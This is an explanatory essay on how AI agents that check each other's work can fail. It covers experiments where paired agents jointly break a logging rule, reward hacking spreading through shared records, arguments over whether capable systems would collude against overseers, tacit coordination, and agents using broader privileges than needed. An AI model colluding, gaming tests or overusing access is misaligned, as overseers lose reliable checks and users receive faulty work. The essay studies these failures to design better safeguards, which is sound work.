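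Whistleblowing may be harder to replace. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, nearly three times as many as any other method, and 55% of the tips came from employees. Many employees see things outside their own duties and talk to one another. A narrow agent is designed to see little beyond its task, and the only other agent in a position to notice its misconduct is often the one colluding with it. A company that replaces a department with agents therefore loses many potential witnesses. Customers and suppliers provided almost a third of the tips, so people outside the company should have an easy way to report a suspicious release to a person. In AISI's most serious incident, a human maintainer of an outside project rejected the malicious code.

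The clearest advantage of agents over people is that they are easier to inspect. The engineering colleges in Gujarat typically repeated a measurement ten days after the auditor's visit, when the true level of pollution could have changed. A company can save exactly what a reviewing agent saw and give it to another reviewer, or rerun the same agent with one detail changed. It can also record every message between the agents, but the record may not reveal an agreement they never put into words, as with the players who signalled by reporting sixes. Since agents may behave differently when tested, the checks also need to be unannounced and look like ordinary work.

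A coordinating agent that picks the reviewer and can replace one that rejects too much has the same power that the factories in Gujarat had over their auditors. Ordinary software can instead assign reviewers at random from a list that the coordinator cannot change. The list should include models other than the one that wrote the work. A person or a model outside the list should then recheck a sample of the approvals, as the colleges did with factories they could never be hired to audit.

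## When AI agents check each other's work

Factory auditors in Gujarat were lenient with the companies that paid them. AI agents have no wages to protect, but two agents that check each other's work can still learn to approve it uncritically, often with no discussion between them.

### A rule that neither agent can follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) used a game to show this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two later studies build on the game. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studies what keeps the behaviour going, and in *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) try to remove it through training.

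Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each one, they do separate tasks, such as testing whether code matches its specification. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's tool calls. A log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but each agent can send only about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and both agents must reject every time.

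The pair earns 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work, and in Luo and colleagues' runs the work was correct about 87% of the time. An agent that accepts work without the log therefore averages 8.7 points per verdict, compared with 1.3 for an agent that follows the rule. After each episode the agents learn whether their verdicts were right, and each writes a private note that it keeps for later episodes. The agents are told to maximise the reward while complying with the rule, so the rule should take priority.

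Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at some point in 94% of runs. Luo and colleagues reanalysed part of the data and found rates ranging from 14% of episodes for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Skill at the tasks did not prevent collusion. Claude Opus 4.6 did its own tasks best of the ten but colluded in 82% of episodes.

Most agents loosened the rule in their private notes before they broke it, including 98 of the 100 running on Qwen3.6. After such a note, agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 64% of the time, compared with 11% after other notes. The notes may record a change that had already begun, but they show that the agents knew about the rule and found reasons not to follow it.

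### Removing the reward, the partner or the memory

If the reward starts this behaviour, removing the reward ought to stop it. Cahyono tested this on three models, using only the code-checking tasks and an even narrower channel. Each pair played until both agents had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono saved the histories of 15 such pairs for each model and resumed all 45 several times, changing one thing each time. Including the comparison groups and smaller trials, the study took 1,325 runs. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

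| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| The reward stops and the agents know | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| A fresh agent replaces one partner, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
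| A fresh agent replaces one partner, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both agents lose their memory, no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents lose their memory, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |

Telling the agents that the reward had ended made almost no difference to two of the models. The penalty did little unless a message explained it, and even then it worked well on only one model. Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain this. When Cahyono gave agents that had not yet colluded a new rule allowing summaries, they switched from rejecting to accepting almost at once.

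Once the reward has stopped, the zeros after replacing one partner overstate the improvement, because an episode counts only if both agents accept and the newcomer never did. The remaining agent still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. In the release team, the reviewer checks the writer but not vice versa, so one lax reviewer would be enough to let a bad change through.

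While the reward continued, newcomers also learned to accept, and using a different model did not prevent this. Cahyono paired a remaining colluder with a newcomer from another model in 90 runs, and collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of them. When both agents were new and ran on different models, collusion formed in 38 of 90 runs. A company that replaces its reviewer's model but keeps the old incentives may soon see collusion again.

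Deleting the agents' past messages stopped collusion in GPT-6-Luna pairs and reduced the rate to 45% in Gemini pairs, but it stayed at 100% in DeepSeek pairs. Deleting the private notes had little effect, although the agents had first loosened the rule in those notes. By then, the messages and the reasons they had given for earlier verdicts could support the same conclusion.

The most reliable fix was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit in the channel and then planted faults in Bob's work. Alice had a history of accepting work without evidence, but it accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

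These figures may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. In a small trial with data-search tasks, GPT-6-Luna pairs nearly stopped colluding when told that the reward had ended, and both agents accepted in one of 25 episodes.

### Whether this deserves to be called collusion

The word suggests a secret agreement against someone else's interests, but much of this behaviour looks more innocent. An office worker whose company demands a form that no longer exists will probably start approving requests without it. Cahyono calls the agents' first acceptances a reasonable adaptation to a rule they could not follow. Only five of the 15 Gemini pairs, four of the DeepSeek pairs and none of the GPT-6-Luna pairs made an explicit deal when they started.

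The GPT-6-Luna agents that colluded were also honest about it. Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether the log had arrived, and warned the agent that its partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. None of the 60 answers was false. In another test, Bob admitted that its work might be wrong and asked Alice to accept it anyway, in return for an earlier acceptance. Alice accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. Partners in a real conspiracy would presumably have covered for each other more often.

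The case for calling this collusion is that each agent was supposed to hold the other to the rule, and both stopped doing so. That is enough if collusion means jointly breaking a rule that each role should uphold against the other, whatever the agents' motives. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also infer collusion from behaviour, by measuring how far a group's actions lower the score that the whole system is supposed to maximise. By this measure, whether the agents in the game colluded depends on what the operator wanted. If the operator wanted correct verdicts, they did not collude, because accepting everything raises the score from about 13% to 87%. They did collude if the operator wanted every acceptance to rest on a full log.

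The operator presumably wrote the rule for cases where the work is wrong, and the agents handled those cases badly. About 13% of the work in Luo and colleagues' runs was wrong, and acceptances of wrong work made up 10.5% of the untrained agents' verdicts. By reading a summary instead of the log, the agents let most of the faulty work through.

"Joint rule-breaking" would be a more exact name for this behavior. Under either name, when two agents that are meant to catch each other's faults break a rule together, the team loses that safeguard, so both agents count as failed roles in a minimal cut set. But the experiments are weak evidence about scheming. The agents settled on a convenient reading of a rule because their feedback repeatedly marked it as correct, and they admitted it when asked.

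### Training agents to insist on the evidence

One obvious remedy is to punish agents during training for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues show why this is hard to get right. Suppose an agent scores +1 for accepting correct work or rejecting faulty work, −1 for rejecting correct work, and −(1 + λ) for accepting faulty work, where λ is the extra penalty. If the work is correct with probability p, an agent without the log still does better by accepting whenever

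λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

Rejecting is worthwhile only if λ exceeds about 11 at p = 0.87, or 196 at p = 0.99. The penalty has to grow as the agents get better at their tasks, and an agent rarely encounters the faulty work that would trigger it.

When an agent doesn't have the log, the PROVE training method scores it 0 for rejecting its partner's work and −1 for accepting it, whether or not the verdict is correct. Rejecting therefore always scores better, however reliable the partner. When the agent has the log, it scores +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The same model also has to do its own tasks, so PROVE rewards it separately for getting those right. A version trained without this reward became worse at the tasks.

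Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games and tested it on ten new sequences of tasks. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while the agents' success rate at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. The trained agents still received the original feedback during the test, and because they rejected more often, they were told they had been "wrong" more than three times as often as the untrained agents. The effect of the training also held when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

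A trained agent also resisted an untrained partner. It accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when neither agent had the training. The untrained partner did not adopt this behaviour and still accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts.

An agent could score well in this game by rejecting everything, but a release team with such a reviewer would never ship anything. So Luo and colleagues also tested the agents with a channel wide enough for the log. When the full log arrived, the trained agents accepted 92% of the time, the same as before training. But 21% of all their verdicts were still acceptances without the full log, down from 35%, even when Luo and colleagues ignored formatting differences between the log and the copy. The training worked much better when the log could never arrive than when an agent had to notice that part of it was missing.

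Luo and colleagues use a simple text comparison to decide whether a log has arrived. If ordinary software can make that comparison, the enforcement layer can refuse any acceptance that lacks the log, so the team doesn't have to depend on the agent's training. Training would be more valuable for rules that software can't check, such as approving only harmless changes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that PROVE doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess.

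### How one cheat spreads through a team

In the joint-task game, agents learned from their own rewards to break a rule. Agents can also learn to break rules from work that other agents have left in a shared record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Under their instructions, they were not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and they had to report any task they could not complete properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

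Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

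In one of Vaid's experiments, agents still cheated even though an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. Agents could see from the label that the cheat had failed, but they could still learn from its code how to pass the test. Deleting rejected work from the record might help, although Vaid did not test this. When an audit reversed an earlier acceptance and the reversal was recorded, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

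The habit carried over to new problems, but mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's short notes, most of the effect disappeared, and the figures were 39% and 32%. Cahyono's agents kept whole transcripts, which may be why deleting only parts of them often failed. In Vaid's largest experiment, which used networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents that tackled a second problem followed the rule.

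Honest agents could slow the spread if they spoke up early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record showed as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one agent gave a warning and 2 when two did. A warning had almost no effect when an honest agent left it as a note above its own code in the record. A release team with an objector should therefore send the objection directly to the other agents before any software marks the work as approved.

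Models differed a great deal. Among agents running on GPT-4.1, 9% cheated without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% with one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is encouraging, but it was the only Anthropic model in the study. Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and others in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A team that tests candidate models on its past bugs should also test how they behave when they can see other agents' work.

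The record that Vaid's agents shared was a common cause of failure, like the similar training that leads different models to make the same mistakes. If the reviewer reads the same record as the writer, a cheat in it could mislead both. Most of this isn't collusion, because Vaid's agents weren't protecting one another.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Agents that deliberately work together against their overseers are a bigger worry than agents that drift into bad habits. Many AI safety researchers have assumed that several highly capable systems would inevitably collude in this way, which would make separate roles useless against them. Eric Drexler argued against this assumption in 2022 and restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

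Drexler argues that a conspiracy is hard to sustain if it needs many members and any one of them can ruin it. It is also fragile if the members have different histories and conflicting goals, can exchange little information, and know little about one another's situation. Repeated dealings help conspirators because each can see what the others did last time and respond. It is therefore safer to have agents make a single decision with no memory of earlier dealings.

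Organisations have ordinary reasons to build AI systems this way. A company that wants good answers will ask several different models and use others to look for faults in the answers. It will limit which models can send messages to which others, partly to keep the system manageable. Drexler suggests that AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the chosen plans in small steps, and others monitor the work and report to people.

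If ten critics examine each plan and any of them can stop it, a bad plan goes through only when the proposer and all ten critics fail. Those eleven failures form a minimal cut set. Ten copies of one model would add far less protection than ten different critics. Drexler argues only that some arrangements make collusion impractical, so collusion in a badly arranged team does not refute him.

His critics think that sufficiently capable systems would get around any such arrangement. Suppose twenty systems would each get more of what they want by working together against their overseers than by exposing one another. They would not need to share a goal, because each would gain from the deal. They might not even need to talk, since each could work out how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if it expected them to do the same. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying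 Against Humans* gives one reason to expect this. Good reasoners should become more alike, because a given goal in a given situation has a correct course of action, while poor reasoners go wrong in different ways. The article describes this as plausible but not essential to the case for an alliance.

One practical objection is that many teams fill all their roles with copies of one model, which have the least reason to betray each other. Another is that limits on communication between agents are hard to maintain, as OpenAI found when its agents left messages for one another in a shared package service.

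Drexler's conditions already exclude a team of copies, and the objection about leaky channels is a reason to fix the channels. The objection about silent coordination is harder to answer. To predict what the others will do, a system has to know something about who they are, what they want and whether the situation is real or a test. Drexler would withhold this knowledge, but the critics expect a very capable system to infer it anyway. They also assume that the systems have more to gain from cooperating with one another than from doing the job they were trained for, which is far from obvious for an AI reviewer that has always been rewarded for exposing faults.

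### What current models can do without talking

Experiments with current models can test some of Drexler's conditions, but not the claim about superintelligent systems. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. The agents could not send messages but could learn to keep prices high together. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise its profit over a long period, while a "short-sighted" one prioritised immediate profit.

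| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results support Drexler. Different aims and unequal information weakened collusion, and groups of five agents barely colluded. But adding a third agent raised prices, so a larger group does not always collude less. A difference in model size did not help either, because the larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. Pairing a large model with a small one from the same developer is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

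The comparison with reviewers is imperfect because a seller can always make a quick profit by undercutting the others, while a reviewer gains nothing by exposing a writer unless the team sets up a reward for it. The reward in the joint-task game instead discouraged reviewers from exposing writers. That game also had most of the features Drexler warns about, since it involved only two agents with long memories who dealt with each other repeatedly.

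AI models can already coordinate without communicating in simple cases. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on games in which players win only by independently making the same choice. For example, two players might each name a number from 1 to 100. If they chose at random, they would match 1% of the time, but people often settle on numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The models often did as well as people or better, although people clearly beat them on one set of questions that relied more on shared culture. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families, which is another reason to vary the models in a team.

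More reasoning did not make the models better at this. GPT-oss-120B sometimes did worse when it reasoned for longer, and it often ended a long argument by choosing whichever option came first in a shuffled list. This is weak evidence against the view that better reasoners will converge. However, the main results come from models much less capable than today's best, and choosing the same word from a list is much easier than agreeing on a plan to deceive someone.

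Nakamura and colleagues gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel, without suggesting that they use it for their own benefit. In 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to its teammates with the channel than without it. That is only slightly more than the roughly half that would show some gain by chance if the channel made no difference. When the researchers told the pair to put its own results first, the number rose to 15.

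The agents' messages did not reliably predict their actions. Some pairs planned to collude and then acted normally, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious. A team that reads only the messages will therefore raise some false alarms and miss some real collusion. In a simulated hospital, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs without it, so limiting each role's privileges also limits what a successful conspiracy can do.

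Most of these experiments used ordinary models that were not told to undermine anything. Luo and colleagues note that AI control research examines safeguards that should hold even if models are subverting them, so evaluations with deliberately subversive models can expose weaknesses that ordinary models would not.

For the release team, Drexler's preference for reviewers without memory fits the results of the joint-task game. The untrained agents that Luo and colleagues tested never accepted without the log in the first episode, because they had not yet received the feedback that taught them to. A reviewer that starts fresh with every change would never accumulate that feedback, but it could not notice harm that someone builds up over several releases. The team could give that job to an objector that sees the full history, and make sure nobody rewards it for letting releases through.

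## What separation costs in finished work

Each role the release team adds has to read its input, do its part and pass on the result, and each restriction removes something an agent might have used, so some work takes longer or never gets finished. Jing's strictest system refused 11.1% of normal tasks, and CaMeL halved the number of tasks an agent completed in one test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they stop.

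### What L3M's agents could do with less access

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much less work an agent finishes under separation, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which gives an agent a computer and an instruction, then tests the result automatically. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times in every version of the experiment. One version used Claude Code with all its permission checks turned off. Another used L3M with a shell, or command line, and no review. A third used L3M without a shell, so that every tool either had effects that L3M could undo or had limits set in advance, such as a list of permitted websites.

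The last column of the table counts text tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, which are unrelated to L3M's access tokens.

| Version | Tasks solved within three attempts | Text tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, unrestricted | 59.5% | 4.4 million |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 7.7 million |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 7.7 million |

The gap between the first two versions probably comes mostly from L3M being new. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned its instructions, tool descriptions or handling of long conversations. Both versions made about 53 model calls per successful attempt, but L3M used 74% more text. Removing the shell barely changed that figure, which suggests that the extra text comes from the software around the model rather than the limits on access. Tuning may not explain the whole gap, though, because Claude Code's shell,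 unlike L3M's, had internet access.

The drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is better evidence of how much a restriction reduces finished work, since the two versions ran on the same system and differed only in whether the agent had a shell. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the safer tools can do about two-thirds of what the shell can. The loss looks larger when counted by individual attempts, since 34 succeeded with the shell and 18 without it. But Terminal-Bench consists of work people normally do at a command line. A role that only turns bug reports into tickets would lose little or nothing without a shell.

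### The price of a reviewer

Eisenach and colleagues also tested a separate reviewer, the cheaper model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no tools. It judged each shell command along with the agent's reason for running it. If it objected, the agent could withdraw the command, switch to a safer tool or defend its choice. Unresolved disagreements would normally go to a person, but the test used an automatic answer instead, always "yes" in one version and always "no" in another.

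With review, each attempt used about 85% more model calls and 50% more text tokens. Review had no clear effect on success, since the agents solved 40.5% of tasks with the automatic "yes" and 43.2% with the automatic "no", a difference of one task. It lengthened successful attempts by roughly three to five minutes, from an average of 25 minutes.

Only 2.4% of the reviewed commands would have gone to a person. Judging from the averages, a successful attempt involved around 20 reviewed commands, so a person would have made about one decision every two attempts, compared with about 20 per attempt if they had approved every shell command themselves.

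No agent in this test was hostile, so the results measure how review affects ordinary work but not how well it catches harmful commands. A reviewer that approved everything unread would have achieved the same success rate with fewer resources. The reviewer initially objected to about a third of the commands, but when the agent defended its choice, the reviewer gave way about nine times in ten. Giving way is reasonable when agents are honest, but a scheming agent would also defend its commands.

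### Which tasks gain from a team

L3M's reviewer checked one agent's work. Dividing the work among agents can reduce what gets finished much more, or can make up for the loss, depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from three developers. In one kind, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. The others had a coordinator, a discussion among equals, or both. All five setups had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget.

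| Task | Single agent's success | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Using several agents improved financial analysis because they could work on different parts at once. One could read company filings while another followed news about regulation. Crafting in Minecraft, however, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the ingredients and made the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages about these tasks.

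A software release is closer to the Minecraft case, because nobody can review a change before someone has written it. The team should therefore expect a split to slow the work, and should justify the split by the harm it prevents. That justification will matter more as models improve. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, though they call this a practical rule and not a universal law.

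They also estimated that errors multiplied the extra work they caused by 17.2 as they spread when agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work first. These figures come from counting text tokens in the agents' records, and they make the problem sound worse than it is. By the simpler measure of failed tasks, teams did only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as badly as single agents. The difference between the arrangements still suggests that a check between two roles stops some mistakes from spreading.

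### What gets lost in a hand-off

The messages themselves use few tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each one twice, once for the agent that writes it and once for the agent that reads it. By that method a 2,000-token ticket uses about 4,000 tokens, compared with the millions that L3M's agents used on a task. The larger loss comes from what the ticket leaves out, because a narrow channel keeps out useful details along with dangerous ones. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this loss with the data-processing inequality, which also limits how much L3M's private agent can leak. Given equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts.

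*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) comes closest to testing a split by privilege. It divided a customer-service agent into a planner that talked to the customer, a database agent that alone could use the tools, and an adviser on company policy. In the main comparison, the team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the undivided agent's, and the team cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much to run.

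Much of the trouble arose between the planner and the database agent. Only 25% of the planner's orders to change something went through exactly as written. Some named a tool that did not exist, and others used the wrong labels for the details. The planner had little chance of doing better because it had not seen the descriptions of the database agent's tools. In a small trial, showing it the descriptions without letting it use the tools raised the figure to 72%. Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment with this change, so the 28-point loss partly reflects a design mistake. The release team can avoid the same mistake by telling the writer exactly what the reviewer and the signing software require, which gives the writer no new privileges.

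The split also brought no clear gain in safety. The team made wrongful changes to the database in 43 of 1,950 conversations, compared with 55 for the single agent, a difference that could easily be chance. Conversations that failed because the agent never made a necessary change rose from 126 to 268, and another 666 ended when the team ran out of budget. But the adviser could not block an order, so these results are weak evidence about a reviewer that can. The models were also small and far weaker than today's best.

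Coding agents have had similar difficulties. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program and let them message each other as they worked. Pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that built both features. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises about which code they would change, and misjudged what their partners were doing. The release team avoids some of this by having only one writer. If it also splits the writing, it should expect more failed merges and no added protection unless the writers check each other.

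Having several agents agree on an answer can also waste tokens. *PACE* (2026) cites a finding that consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many text tokens as having one agent correct its own work, and was no more accurate.

### How people wear the split down

These drawbacks become a safety problem when people try to avoid them. If a writer keeps failing because it lacks a permission, its team will be tempted to grant that permission permanently. The team might also merge the writer and the reviewer to remove a hand-off. And someone who must approve too many requests may stop reading them, which could be why people accept about 93% of Claude Code's requests.

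The survey evidence is consistent with this, although most of it comes from companies that sell security products. Illumio, one such company, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and only 49% could see and audit everything an agent did. When respondents chose their two main controls on AI, they were least likely to pick an explicit definition of what an agent may do. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara blames friction, saying that nobody wants to disrupt an agent that is already useful, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better and rarely do.

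People may also not know that the restrictions are missing. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, another security company. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The others relied on broad standing permissions, which Cequence says some never reviewed.

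The trend may depend on what the agents do. In a Darktrace survey, only 14% of security professionals let AI act independently when responding to threats, and 70% required a person's approval. Code is more worrying for the release team. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* found that agents could change code repositories at 25% of organisations, and that 91% of organisations learned what an agent had done only after it had acted.

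Agents given more access than they need are likely to use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents commonly chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have done the job, especially after the weaker one had failed temporarily. Instructions to prefer the weaker tool helped only a little in those cases. So if someone adds a permission to get past one failed task, the agent may keep using it routinely.

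### When the release team should pay for a reviewer

Some restrictions need no calculation. The reader never uses the signing key, so keeping the key away from it costs nothing in finished work. A reviewer does cost something on every release. Compared with letting the writer release its own code, adding one is worthwhile on average if

(p₁ − p₂)H > m + dv + fw.

Here p₁ is the chance that a release is seriously bad without the reviewer, p₂ is the chance with it, and H is the harm such a release does. The cost of the extra model calls is m, the delay in hours is d, and the cost per hour of delay is v. The reviewer wrongly rejects a share f of good releases, and each wrongful rejection costs w.

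Suppose the model calls cost $10, a one-hour delay costs $40, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good releases at a cost of $1,000 each. The right-hand side is then $10 + $40 + (5% × $1,000) = $100. An hour is much longer than the delay in L3M's test, but some releases will have to wait for a person.

A bad release does more harm the longer it stays available. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that detection and response took 15 hours on average in a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. If 5,000 people install the program every hour and each suffers $20 of damage, a bad release that stays available for 15 hours does 15 × 5,000 × $20 = $1.5 million of harm.

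If the writer and the reviewer are equally likely to fail and 30% of failures have a common cause, as in the beta-factor example, a 1% chance of a bad release falls to a p₂ of 0.305%. A 0.01% chance falls to about 0.003%.

| Release | Chance of a bad release without review | Harm if bad | Average harm avoided | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool | 1% | $2,000 | $14 | $100 |
| Public program | 1% | $1.5 million | $10,425 | $100 |
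| Public program, more reliable writer | 0.01% | $1.5 million | $105 | $100 |
| Urgent fix to that program | 0.01% | $1.5 million | $105 | $5,060 |

Review is well worth doing for the public program but not for the internal tool. With the more reliable writer, it is barely worth doing. The team can decide without knowing the exact chance of failure. For the public program, it only has to judge whether more than about one in 10,500 unreviewed releases would be bad.

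A second reviewer with the same weaknesses is harder to justify. Even at the 1% failure rate, it would avoid only about $73 of harm per release and cost another $100. Sending each release to 1% of users first could prevent more harm. If that reduced the harm from $1.5 million to $15,000, the first reviewer would avoid only about $104 per release, barely more than its $100 cost. However, staging would also delay the full release.

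In the last row, attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and every hour without the fix costs users $5,000. Review looks far too expensive at that rate, but skipping it for urgent fixes would give a compromised or scheming writer a reason to call every change urgent. It would be better to shorten the delay, for instance by keeping a person on call. If review took only a minute, the delay would cost about $83 and the total cost of review would be about $143, not far above the $105 of harm that review avoids.

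These averages work best for honest mistakes. An outsider is more likely to attack a program with many users, so p₁ may rise with H, and a scheming agent can behave well for hundreds of releases before it acts. A clean record is therefore a poor reason to remove the reviewer. Averages are also a poor guide when a single bad release could destroy the company, so a team in that position should keep the roles separate even where the table shows a small loss.
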